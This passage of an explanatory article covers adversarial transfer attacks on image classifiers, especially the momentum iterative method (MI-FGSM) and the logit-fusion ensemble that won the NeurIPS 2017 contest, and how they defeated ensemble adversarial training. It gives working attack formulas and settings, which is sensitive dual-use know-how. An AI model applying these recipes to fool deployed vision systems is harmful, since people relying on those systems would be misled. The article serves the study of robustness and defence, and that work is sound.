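# Momentum-based transfer attacks: Tsinghua's winning entries at NeurIPS 2017 and what followed

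## Adversarial examples and attacks on models the attacker cannot see

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that label photographs with words such as "pug" or "viaduct". A change too small for a person to notice can make such a network return an unrelated label with high confidence. An image made to fool one network often fools others, which researchers call transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a model they have (the surrogate model) and uses the altered image against a model they do not have (the target model).

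In 2017 the AI research group Google Brain ran a competition on such attacks and defences against them at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, then called NIPS. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three tracks. It won the two attack tracks by adding momentum to an older step-by-step method.

### What an attacker gets from the gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting the network's weights to lower a loss function $J(x, y)$, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. Each adjustment uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$. This gradient has one entry for every colour value of every pixel. The sign of an entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss, and its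 size shows how steeply the loss changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to show why tiny changes to an input can be enough to fool a model. Suppose the model scores an image by the product $w^\top x$, and the attacker may change each of the $n$ input values by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker can raise the score most by moving every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. This increase grows with $n$, even though the limit on each value stays the same. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values, so very small changes to each add up to a large change in the score.

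They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for this to apply to them too. The attack they derived from the idea does work on deep networks, but its success supports the theory less than it seems to. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by mapping the regions of input space in which a network's output is exactly linear. Clean images and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one.

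In this literature, the cap $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, is usually 16 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116, and every value in the image may change at once. The budget is a convenient stand-in for "too small to matter to a person", but it covers only some of the changes a person would ignore. A model that resists changes within the budget may still fail when someone makes large changes to a few background pixels.

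The attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The iterative version (I-FGSM, also called the basic iterative method) takes several small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y))\}$$

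Clipping pulls any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. Both formulas describe non-targeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, which aims for one chosen wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

### What the attacker knows

All of this requires the model's weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' report on the 2017 contest, sorts attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and every weight, while a black-box attacker has neither. Some black-box attackers can still send the target inputs and use its outputs to build a copy of the model or to search directly for an image that fools it. The hardest case is the black-box attacker who cannot query the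 target while making the images, and so has to make images that fool most models and hope that the target is among them. Here, "black-box" means this last case unless a query-based attack is specified.

Transfer is also useful for testing defences. Many defences work, sometimes unintentionally, by gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the boundaries between labels almost unchanged. White-box attacks then fail, so the model looks robust. An adversarial image made on another network doesn't need the defended model's gradient, so it can still cross those boundaries.

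### How researchers found transfer and first used it

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported both adversarial examples in deep networks and their transfer between networks. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label they chose. They made AlexNet, an early classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich".

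The researchers tested transfer on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images into halves with no images in common and trained separate networks on each. Examples made for a network from one half fooled an identically built network from the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, raised the rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

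Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned the observation into an attack on a remote system. The attacker starts with a few images of the right general kind, has the target label them, and trains a local substitute on the answers. The attacker then makes new images by shifting the existing ones in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, has the target label those too, and trains again. After six rounds, they ran FGSM on the substitute, and a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, mislabelled 84.24% of the resulting images. When the starting set was 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the figure was still 78.72%, although that substitute classified only 67% of clean digits correctly.

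A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), tested transfer between other kinds of model as well as neural networks. Examples made on a logistic regression model, one of the simplest classifiers, fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Examples made on other kinds of model fooled deep networks least often, between 0.82% and 38.27% of the time. Attacks using 800 queries per model also made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial inputs, respectively.

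These rates are high partly because the task was easy for the attacker. The researchers had set up the hosted models on their own accounts, and the changes were as large as 0.25 or 0.3 of the full brightness range. People tolerate changes that large in near-black-and-white digits but would not in photographs. The attacks on hosted models also needed queries.

### Liu and colleagues on ImageNet

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether these results held for large networks on photographs, without querying the target. It used five ImageNet classifiers (three sizes of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five labelled correctly. Non-targeted examples transferred readily. When an optimiser altered the images over 100 steps to fool one network, the other networks labelled only 5% to 39% of them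 correctly, depending on the pair.

Targeted examples rarely transferred. The surrogate returned the chosen label every time, but the other four networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the images. Part of the reason is that a targeted attack must produce one particular label out of ImageNet's 1,000, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Liu and colleagues took a flat slice through input space around one image and counted the labels that each network returned anywhere on it. No network returned more than 21, so for almost any label an attacker might choose, that slice contained no successful image.

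Their remedy was to attack several networks at once. They averaged the probabilities $J_i(x)$ that $k$ surrogates give to each label, with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, and searched for an image that gives the chosen label $y^\star$ a high average:

$$\mathrm{argmin}_{x^\star} \; -\log\Big(\big(\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i J_i(x^\star)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}_{y^\star}\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x^\star)$$

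Here $\mathbf{1}_{y^\star}$ picks out the probability of the chosen label, and the last term penalises distance from the original image (in practice $\lambda$ was set to zero). The hope was that an image that fools four networks would exploit a weakness the fifth shares. With four networks as surrogates, the held-out fifth returned the chosen label for 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Non-targeted ensemble attacks left the held-out network with at most 6% accuracy.

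These results look better than they would under the later standard, for two reasons. When the held-out model was a ResNet, the surrogates still included two other ResNets, which probably helped. The changes to the images were also large, with a root-mean-square difference of about 30 brightness levels for the targeted ensemble attack and about 17 for the non-targeted one. A budget of $\epsilon = 16$ cannot produce a root-mean-square change above 16, so none of these results carries over directly to the competition setting.

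The paper also examined why attacks transfer and found conflicting evidence. The gradients of different networks for the same image were almost at right angles, which goes against Goodfellow's explanation that attacks transfer because their direction lines up with weights that different models share. However, on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish, the boundaries of the region that each network labelled correctly nearly coincided. All five networks also stopped recognising the fish sooner along VGG-16's gradient than along a random direction. Only VGG-16 had a small hole inside its correct region, and an attack that lands there fools only VGG-16. The pictures are suggestive, but they show two dimensions out of hundreds of thousands, for one image. Experiments that could distinguish between the explanations came later.

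Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service whose training data, model type and label set they did not know. They judged subjectively that 76% of the targeted examples made on an ensemble of models received labels irrelevant to the picture, and 18% received labels close to the target label. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the shares were 57% and 2%.

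### Why more steps did not help

By 2017 there was evidence that building the strongest possible attack on the surrogate did not work for an attacker who could not query the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures on one copy of Inception v3, a Google classifier, and tried them on a second copy that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. The budget was 16 brightness levels per pixel, and the iterative attacks took 20 steps of one level each. The third attack in the table is iterative and pushes towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

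| Attack | Error on the surrogate | Error on the second copy | Transfer rate among successful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 100% | 32% | 13% |

The last column counts only images that the surrogate got right when clean and wrong after the attack. This made the effect look dramatic and, for I-FGSM, overstates it. Over all images, I-FGSM did one percentage point worse than FGSM on the second copy and three points worse on the newer Inception v4 (42% against 45%), differences that are barely detectable with 1,000 images. The unexplained result was that I-FGSM's twenty steps added 13 points of error on the surrogate but none on the target. The least-likely-label attack did transfer poorly. Its error was 32%, but networks of this kind mislabel about 22% of clean images anyway, so the attack had hardly any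 effect.

Liu and colleagues had seen something similar at larger distortions, where their 100-step optimiser beat a single gradient step on the surrogate but did no better on other models. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio conjectured, without testing it, that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of one network, and they advised using single-step attacks against unseen models. With the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), the Tsinghua team tried to keep the strength of many steps without losing transfer.

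### Ensemble adversarial training

The same paper tested adversarial training, a defence that mixes adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made the examples with a one-step attack because slower attacks took a lot of computation on ImageNet. This raised Inception v3's accuracy against one-step attacks at $\epsilon = 16$ from 29.5% to 73.9%, but the trained network scored 1.5% against the iterative least-likely-label attack. The researchers found the table above somewhat reassuring, because an attacker without the weights can make little use of iterative attacks if they transfer badly.

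Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the apparent robustness was partly an illusion. When the training examples come from a one-step attack on the very network in training, there are two ways for the loss on them to fall. The network can become hard to fool. Or its loss surface can become sharply curved around each training image, so that the gradient there points somewhere useless and the one-step attack produces feeble examples. The second outcome is gradient masking, and the authors found clear signs of it in the adversarially trained Inception v3:

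- One-step examples computed on the network itself caused 26.6% errors, while examples carried over from an ordinary Inception v4 caused 36.3%. An attacker was better off without the defended model's gradient.
- When the attacker first took a small random step away from the image and only then computed the gradient, white-box error jumped from 26.6% to 64.8%.

Their fix was to take some of the adversarial training examples from other networks that had been trained beforehand and frozen. The source changes from batch to batch, rotating between the network in training and one of the frozen networks. Examples from a frozen network do not depend on the new network's weights, so the new network cannot weaken them by curving its own loss surface. It can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly. These examples are also reasonably hard, because adversarial examples transfer between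 networks.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested the trained models on examples from networks that had played no part in training, and recorded the worst error over 20 such attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger Google network, the worst error was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with one-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the ensemble version, while error on clean images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. On Inception v3, using three frozen networks instead of two barely changed the worst error on transferred examples (33.4% against 34.0%), but it made the model much weaker against white-box one-step attacks because the model saw fewer of its own examples during training. They concluded that most of the benefit came from training on examples that did not depend on the model being trained, and that a greater variety of source networks added little.

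The Inception ResNet v2 model finished first of 70 submissions in the competition's first development round, scoring 95.3% against the runner-up's 89.9%. Its developers then released it publicly, and most of the top defences in the final round built on it. It was the strongest public ImageNet defence the Tsinghua attackers faced.

Ensemble adversarial training was about as weak against white-box iterative attacks as its predecessors. The paper's theorem bounds the error only for future black-box attackers who are not "much stronger", on average, than those in training. In the paper's tests, plain FGSM was the most damaging transferred attack, and iterative attacks did less harm because so few of their examples transferred. The case for the defence therefore relied on the earlier observation that iterative attacks transfer badly, while the Tsinghua team was working on one that would transfer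 well.

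## How the momentum attack works and how its authors tested it

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) addresses a weakness in each of the older attacks. FGSM's single step works only if the loss keeps rising all the way to the edge of the budget, and often it doesn't. I-FGSM can climb into a local maximum of the loss that exists only in the surrogate. The paper describes FGSM as underfitting the surrogate and I-FGSM as overfitting it, as Kurakin and colleagues had suspected. Six of the seven authors worked at Tsinghua and the seventh at Intel Labs China.

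Their remedy was momentum, a technique that the mathematician Boris Polyak published in 1964 to speed up optimisation. A plain gradient method follows the gradient at its current position, while a method with momentum follows a running total of past gradients, so one unusual gradient has little effect on its course. People often compare it to a heavy ball that rolls through small dips.

### The algorithm

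The attacker chooses the budget $\epsilon$, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$. The running total $g$ starts at zero, the attack starts from the original image, and the step size is $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. Each step of MI-FGSM then has two lines:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

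In the first line, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient for the current image, divides it by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) and adds the result to $\mu$ times the old total. In the second line, the attacker moves each colour value up or down by $\alpha$, according to the sign of its entry in the new total.

I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so it doesn't need the division. The sizes of the gradients start to matter once an attacker adds them up across steps, and Dong and colleagues noticed that these sizes varied from step to step. This is partly because classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Its gradient is close to zero while the network is almost certain of the correct label, and it grows as the attack reduces that certainty. A few large late gradients could therefore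 outweigh the early ones, so the attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm, which makes the absolute values of each new contribution add up to 1. Dong and colleagues thought any other norm would also work.

A gradient from $j$ steps ago has weight $\mu^j$ in the running total, where $\mu$ is the decay factor. With $\mu = 0$ the attack is I-FGSM, and with $\mu = 1$ the total is the plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far. Above 1, older gradients have more weight than newer ones. In a ten-step attack with $\mu = 2$, the first gradient has a final weight of 512, against 511 for the other nine together. As $\mu$ rises further, the first gradient almost entirely determines the total, and the attack approaches FGSM applied over several steps.

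Each of the $T$ steps moves a value by at most $\epsilon/T$, so no value can leave the budget, and the attacker needs clipping only to keep brightness between 0 and 255. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out the drawback that the attacker has to fix the number of steps in advance. An attacker who has run ten steps and wants twenty must start again with smaller ones.

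Tao and colleagues also object to the sign function. Taking the sign of a gradient divides each entry by its own size, and simple convex counterexamples show that methods that do this may never converge to the best point. They instead divide by a running average of the total's past squares, prove that the new attack converges on convex problems, and report that it transfers better. The proof doesn't directly apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the image. A transfer attacker also doesn't particularly need to reach the exact maximum of the surrogate's loss.

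### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 6, and the attacker takes three steps with $\mu = 1$. The step size is then 2. Suppose also that both attacks receive the same three gradients. (In a real attack the two images would differ after the second step, and so would the gradients.)

| Step | Raw gradient | Divided by its L1 norm | Running total $g$ | Change so far, I-FGSM | Change so far, MI-FGSM |
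|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.05) | (0.8, −0.2) | (1.55, 0.05) | (4, 0) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.05, 0.55) | (6, 2) | (6, 6) |

The attacks first differ at the second step. The gradient for the second pixel is now −0.05, and I-FGSM moves that pixel back by a full step despite the gradient's small size. MI-FGSM adds the normalised value, −0.2, to its accumulated 0.25. The total is still positive, so it moves the pixel forward again. I-FGSM ends at (6, 2) and MI-FGSM at (6, 6).

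The margin was small. If the second gradient had been (0.2, −0.08), its normalised second entry would have been −0.29, the total would have fallen below zero, and MI-FGSM would also have ended at (6, 2). Without the division by the L1 norm, that pixel's total would have been 1 − 0.08, and the attack would have kept increasing the pixel. Normalising gives weak gradients as much weight as strong ones, which can help or hurt the attack.

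Both results respect the cap of 6 per pixel, but (6, 6) is the larger change. Its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about 8.5, compared with 6.3 for (6, 2). A pixel that reverses once ends up two steps behind, because it takes a step backwards instead of forwards. Momentum prevents some of these reversals, so it tends to leave more pixels close to the limit.

### Variants for an L2 budget and for a chosen label

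The same running total works with other kinds of budget. If the attacker has to keep the L2 norm of the whole change below $\epsilon$, the second line becomes

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

so that each step has length $\alpha$ and pixels with larger entries in the total move further. The targeted version uses the chosen label and subtracts the step, as with the older methods. (The printed formula for the targeted total has the loss where its gradient should be, evidently a slip.)

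### Attacks computed on one surrogate

For their main experiment, Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their models labelled correctly, so ordinary mistakes did not count towards the success rates. Four of the models (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet) had ordinary training. The other three were publicly released models trained with ensemble adversarial training. The budget was 16, the iterative attacks took ten steps, and $\mu$ was 1. The success rates below are for examples made on Inception v3.

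| Model under attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with two frozen networks | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with three frozen networks | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
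| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

MI-FGSM matched I-FGSM on the surrogate and beat both older attacks on every other model. This held for all four surrogates, and in 20 of the 24 pairings of surrogate and target, MI-FGSM's success rate was at least double I-FGSM's. With 1,000 images, the standard error on a success rate of 25% is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 20 points.

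The paper also concludes that I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM, but some of its results don't fit. When Inception v3 was the target, I-FGSM examples made on Inception v4 and Inception ResNet v2 fooled it slightly more often than FGSM examples did (35.8% against 32.7%, and 37.8% against 32.6%).

The attack was still weak against the adversarially trained models. Its highest success rate from any single surrogate was 26.1%, and it never exceeded 15.7% against the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2.

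### Varying the decay factor, the steps and the budget

Dong and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. As they raised $\mu$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the success rate on each of the other ordinary models rose to a single peak at about 1 and then fell. They chose 1 using the same target models on which they reported results, which normally makes a setting look better than it is, but a later study supported the choice. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) repeated the sweep with 10,000 images, a different surrogate (VGG-16) and more varied targets, including two vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another instead of applying local filters. They found the best values at 1.0 and 1.2.

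The number of steps mattered more. As Dong and colleagues raised it from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually declined while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They took this as proof that iterative attacks overfit and that momentum reduces the overfitting.

The standard ten-step comparison overstates momentum's advantage, because ten steps is a bad choice for I-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the default setting, I-FGSM fooled the other networks 36.1% of the time on average and MI-FGSM 55.6%. At the best settings they could find for each attack, the rates were 51.6% and 56.7%, so the gap shrank from 19.5 points to about 5. When they tuned the attacks for a commercial image service, they gave I-FGSM only two steps.

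In that experiment, momentum helped mostly by keeping extra steps from hurting transfer. That is still useful because attackers often need the extra steps. Single-step FGSM fooled its own surrogate on only 55% to 73% of the images in the Tsinghua experiment, and it did worse when it had to fool several surrogates at once.

For the last sweep, the authors raised the budget from 1 to 40 and kept the step size at 1, with ResNet-152 as the target. All three attacks fooled ResNet-152 more often as the budget grew, and MI-FGSM's rate climbed fastest. They concluded that MI-FGSM can reach a given success rate with a smaller, less visible change to the image. But with the step size fixed, a budget of 40 takes 40 steps, which again puts I-FGSM at a disadvantage.

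### Why momentum might help

The authors offered two explanations. One is that momentum carries the attack past small regions where only the surrogate is wrong, like the hole Liu and colleagues had found in VGG-16's plot for the anemone fish image. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient at every step can end up in such a region, and momentum makes this less likely by keeping the attack's direction steadier.

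To support this, they measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction. Averaged over 1,000 images, it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, so momentum does steady the attack. This is close to what momentum does by construction, though, and it leaves open whether steadiness is why the attack transfers better. The plot's scale also runs only from 0.86 to 1, so the differences were fairly small. If "perturbation" here means the total change so far, any attack that takes small steps should score high, since two successive totals differ by only one step.

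*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) found that the gradients from different steps become consistent with one another only after momentum has built up for a few steps, so the early steps of MI-FGSM don't benefit from it. It proposes running the attack for a few steps, keeping the accumulated momentum, and starting again from the clean image. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, it raised MI-FGSM's average from 55.6% to 60.7%.

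The paper gives the other explanation in a single sentence. Steadier directions increase the L2 norm of the change, as in the two-pixel example, and larger changes may transfer better. This explanation is less flattering to the method, because momentum would then work partly by using more of the perturbation budget than I-FGSM does.

In *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (2021), Chen, Tao and colleagues tested how the size of the change to an image affects transfer, using seven optimisation methods, four surrogates and nine targets, all with a budget of 16. They measured size by the root-mean-square change per colour value, which can't exceed the budget. Ordinary iterative attacks typically reached about 7, because many pixels have small gradients that keep changing sign. The momentum version reached about 12. When they added a term to the loss that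 rewarded larger changes, every attack transferred better. When they stopped each attack at a root-mean-square change of 15, almost all the methods transferred about equally well.

In another experiment, they stopped every attack once the surrogate's loss reached the same level. Momentum reached that level with smaller changes than plain gradient ascent, and its examples transferred less well.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports a similar result for commercial image services, where how well attacks transferred correlated with the L2 norm of the change and had little to do with the limit on each pixel's change.

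This is good evidence that size explains much of momentum's advantage over I-FGSM. The direction of the change must matter too, because FGSM pushes nearly every pixel to the limit and so makes larger changes than MI-FGSM, yet it transferred worse in all 24 pairings. The equal results at a root-mean-square change of 15 are also less striking than they look, because at that size almost every pixel is close to its limit and the methods can differ little except in which way each pixel moves. Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers report both norms, since two attacks with the same cap can differ a lot in how visible they are. By that standard, MI-FGSM at a budget of 16 is a more visible attack than I-FGSM at 16.

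### Combining several surrogates

Momentum alone did little against adversarially trained models, so the team also attacked several surrogates at once, as Liu and colleagues had done, and changed the point at which the networks' outputs are combined. A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits $l_k(x)$ of $K$ networks, with weights $w_k$ that sum to one, and computed one loss from the result:

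$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad J(x, y) = -\mathbf{1}_y \cdot \log(\mathrm{softmax}(l(x)))$$

An attacker can also compute each network's loss $J_k$ separately and average the losses. The authors preferred logits because these capture the logarithmic relationships between the probabilities, so the average keeps more of the fine detail in each network's output. A little algebra gives a more concrete difference. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, so the loss under logit fusion equals

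$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k J_k(x, y) + \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{c} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(c)^{w_k}$$

where $p_k(c)$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$. The first term is the average loss. $Z$ is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when all the networks give the same probabilities. An attacker who maximises this sum therefore gains by raising the average loss and also by making the surrogates agree with one another.

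Suppose two networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.1. If both give 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "fox", the loss from their averaged logits is 2.30. If one gives 0.8 to "cat" and the other gives 0.8 to "fox", it drops to 1.90. Averaging the losses or the probabilities gives 2.30 in both cases. Logit fusion therefore favours images that push all the surrogates towards the same wrong label, which plausibly makes an unseen network more likely to choose that label too. Dong and colleagues did not test this.

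For the comparison, they held out each of the four ordinary models in turn and attacked the other three together. The success rates on the held-out model were as follows.

| Held-out model | FGSM, logits | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
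| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Logit fusion performed best on every held-out model, but by a modest margin. With MI-FGSM, it gained 2.6 to 4.6 points over averaging probabilities. Momentum gained much more, 16 to 26 points over I-FGSM.

With three surrogates, I-FGSM clearly beat FGSM on every held-out model, although it had mostly lost with single surrogates. This fits the idea that extra steps hurt transfer by overfitting the image to the peculiarities of one network, and do less harm when the image has to fool three.

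Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied models, using four convolutional networks as surrogates and including two transformers among the targets. Logit fusion reached 82.3%, while the other two ways of averaging reached 73.5% and 72.4%. Attacking the surrogates in turn, one per step, reached 85.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that logit fusion beats the other averaging methods because its gradient is stronger. But MI-FGSM ignores a gradient's overall strength, so the advantage more likely comes from how logit fusion balances the networks against each other. Logit fusion has remained a common default. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) adopts it because it is simple and effective.

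### Results against adversarially trained models

Next, Dong and colleagues held out one adversarially trained model at a time and attacked the other six models together, using 20 steps and the same budget of 16. MI-FGSM fooled the two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 on 37.6% and 40.3% of the images, and the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 on 23.3%. I-FGSM fooled them on 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%, and FGSM did worse than both.

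In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, transferred attacks raised that Inception ResNet v2's error only about 7 points above its error on clean images, whereas the momentum attack caused all of the 23.3%. This result weakens the case for ensemble adversarial training, which had relied on iterative attacks transferring badly.

The test favored the attacker in one respect, though, because each set of six surrogates included the other two adversarially trained models. When one adversarially trained Inception v3 was the target, the other was a surrogate, and the two differed only in which frozen networks had supplied training examples. Dong and colleagues report no run with many ordinary surrogates and no defended ones, so it's unclear from their results how much of the effect came from using more surrogates and how much from including models closely related to the target. The 23.3% is the most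 informative of the three figures, because no other defended model in the set shared the target's architecture. The team's competition entry also used these public defended models as surrogates, and its non-targeted version attacked eight models at once.

Success rates were higher under an L2 budget. Dong and colleagues set it at $16\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of colour values, which is the L2 norm of a change of 16 in every value. MI-FGSM's L2 version fooled the held-out adversarially trained models on 56.4% to 66.5% of the images. This budget allows every change that the cap of 16 allows and many others, including large changes to a few pixels, so the attacks in the two sets of results aren't equally visible.

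Targeted attacks remained hard. Using six surrogates and a budget of 48, three times the usual size, MI-FGSM made the held-out ordinary models return the chosen label for 11.4% to 17.6% of the images, roughly two to three times I-FGSM's rates. The rate stayed below 1% on the adversarially trained models. The authors left this as an open problem.

### Attack as a form of training

At the end of the paper, Dong and colleagues interpret these results by comparing the attack to model training. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it does well on the training data, in the hope that it will also do well on new data. The attack adjusts an image's pixels to fool the surrogates, in the hope that the image will also fool new models. The surrogates therefore correspond to the training data, and transfer corresponds to generalisation.

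The analogy fits the main findings. I-FGSM has a perfect score on the surrogate but a poor one on other models, much as a model that has memorised its training set does badly on new data. Using more surrogates is like training on more data. The authors expected momentum to help for the same reason that, in their view, it usually helps models generalise. They suggested that other techniques for improving generalisation might also improve transfer, which gave later researchers more methods to try.

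The analogy with training a model is weaker as an explanation. An ordinary training set has thousands or millions of examples drawn in the same way as the test data, and the statistical theory of generalisation relies on this. An attack uses between one and eight surrogates, which the attacker picked because they were publicly available, and the target may not resemble them. Zhang and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on settings such as the number of steps and the step size, and that the best values differ between attacks. They warn that this makes comparisons between attacks unreliable.

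### What the choice of models leaves open

All seven networks in the Tsinghua experiments were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and six of them belonged to Google's Inception family. The three defended models were versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. High transfer between such networks might reflect a weakness that all image classifiers share, but it might equally come from the shared training data or common building blocks. The experiments included no model that could be used to distinguish these explanations.

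The results hint that attacks transfer better between networks of the same family. ResNet-152, the only network from outside the Inception family, was the hardest ordinary model to fool, both from every single Inception surrogate and as the held-out model in the ensemble test. Similarity doesn't explain everything, though, because examples made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 65.6% of the time, while examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 only 48.8% of the time. The two networks are equally similar in both directions, so some of the difference must come from how easy each one is to fool and how good a surrogate it makes.

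## What the 2017 competition measured

Dong and colleagues chose which networks to attack in their own experiments, but in the competition every attack ran against every defence that other people had submitted. Kurakin and colleagues organised the contest because researchers tend to test their own defences against attacks they already know, and nobody could prove that a large network was secure. A contest doesn't prove this either, but its attackers want to break the defences, so it imitates a real security problem better than researchers' tests of their own defences do.

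### The design

The contest had separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Entrants submitted programs, which the organisers ran on 100 cloud machines. After three optional development rounds, the final round in October 2017 had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a standard ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 images for practice and kept 5,000 secret for the final. This labelling method tends to select images that are easy for standard networks to classify. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, report that the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 mislabelled only 3.5% of the clean practice images, against about 20% on ImageNet. Ordinary mistakes therefore account for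 very little of the attack success rates in the contest.

For the final, the organisers split the 5,000 images into batches of 100 and randomly chose a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch, using the same budgets for every attack. The average budget was around 10, well below the 16 used in the Tsinghua paper's experiments. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, so an attacker who wanted more surrogates had to take fewer steps. The Tsinghua team competed as TSAIL, the name of its machine-learning group, and its non-targeted attack took a median of 423 seconds per batch.

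A non-targeted attack $a$ earned a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images. Its score was the share of possible points it won over all $N$ images and all defences in the set $D$:

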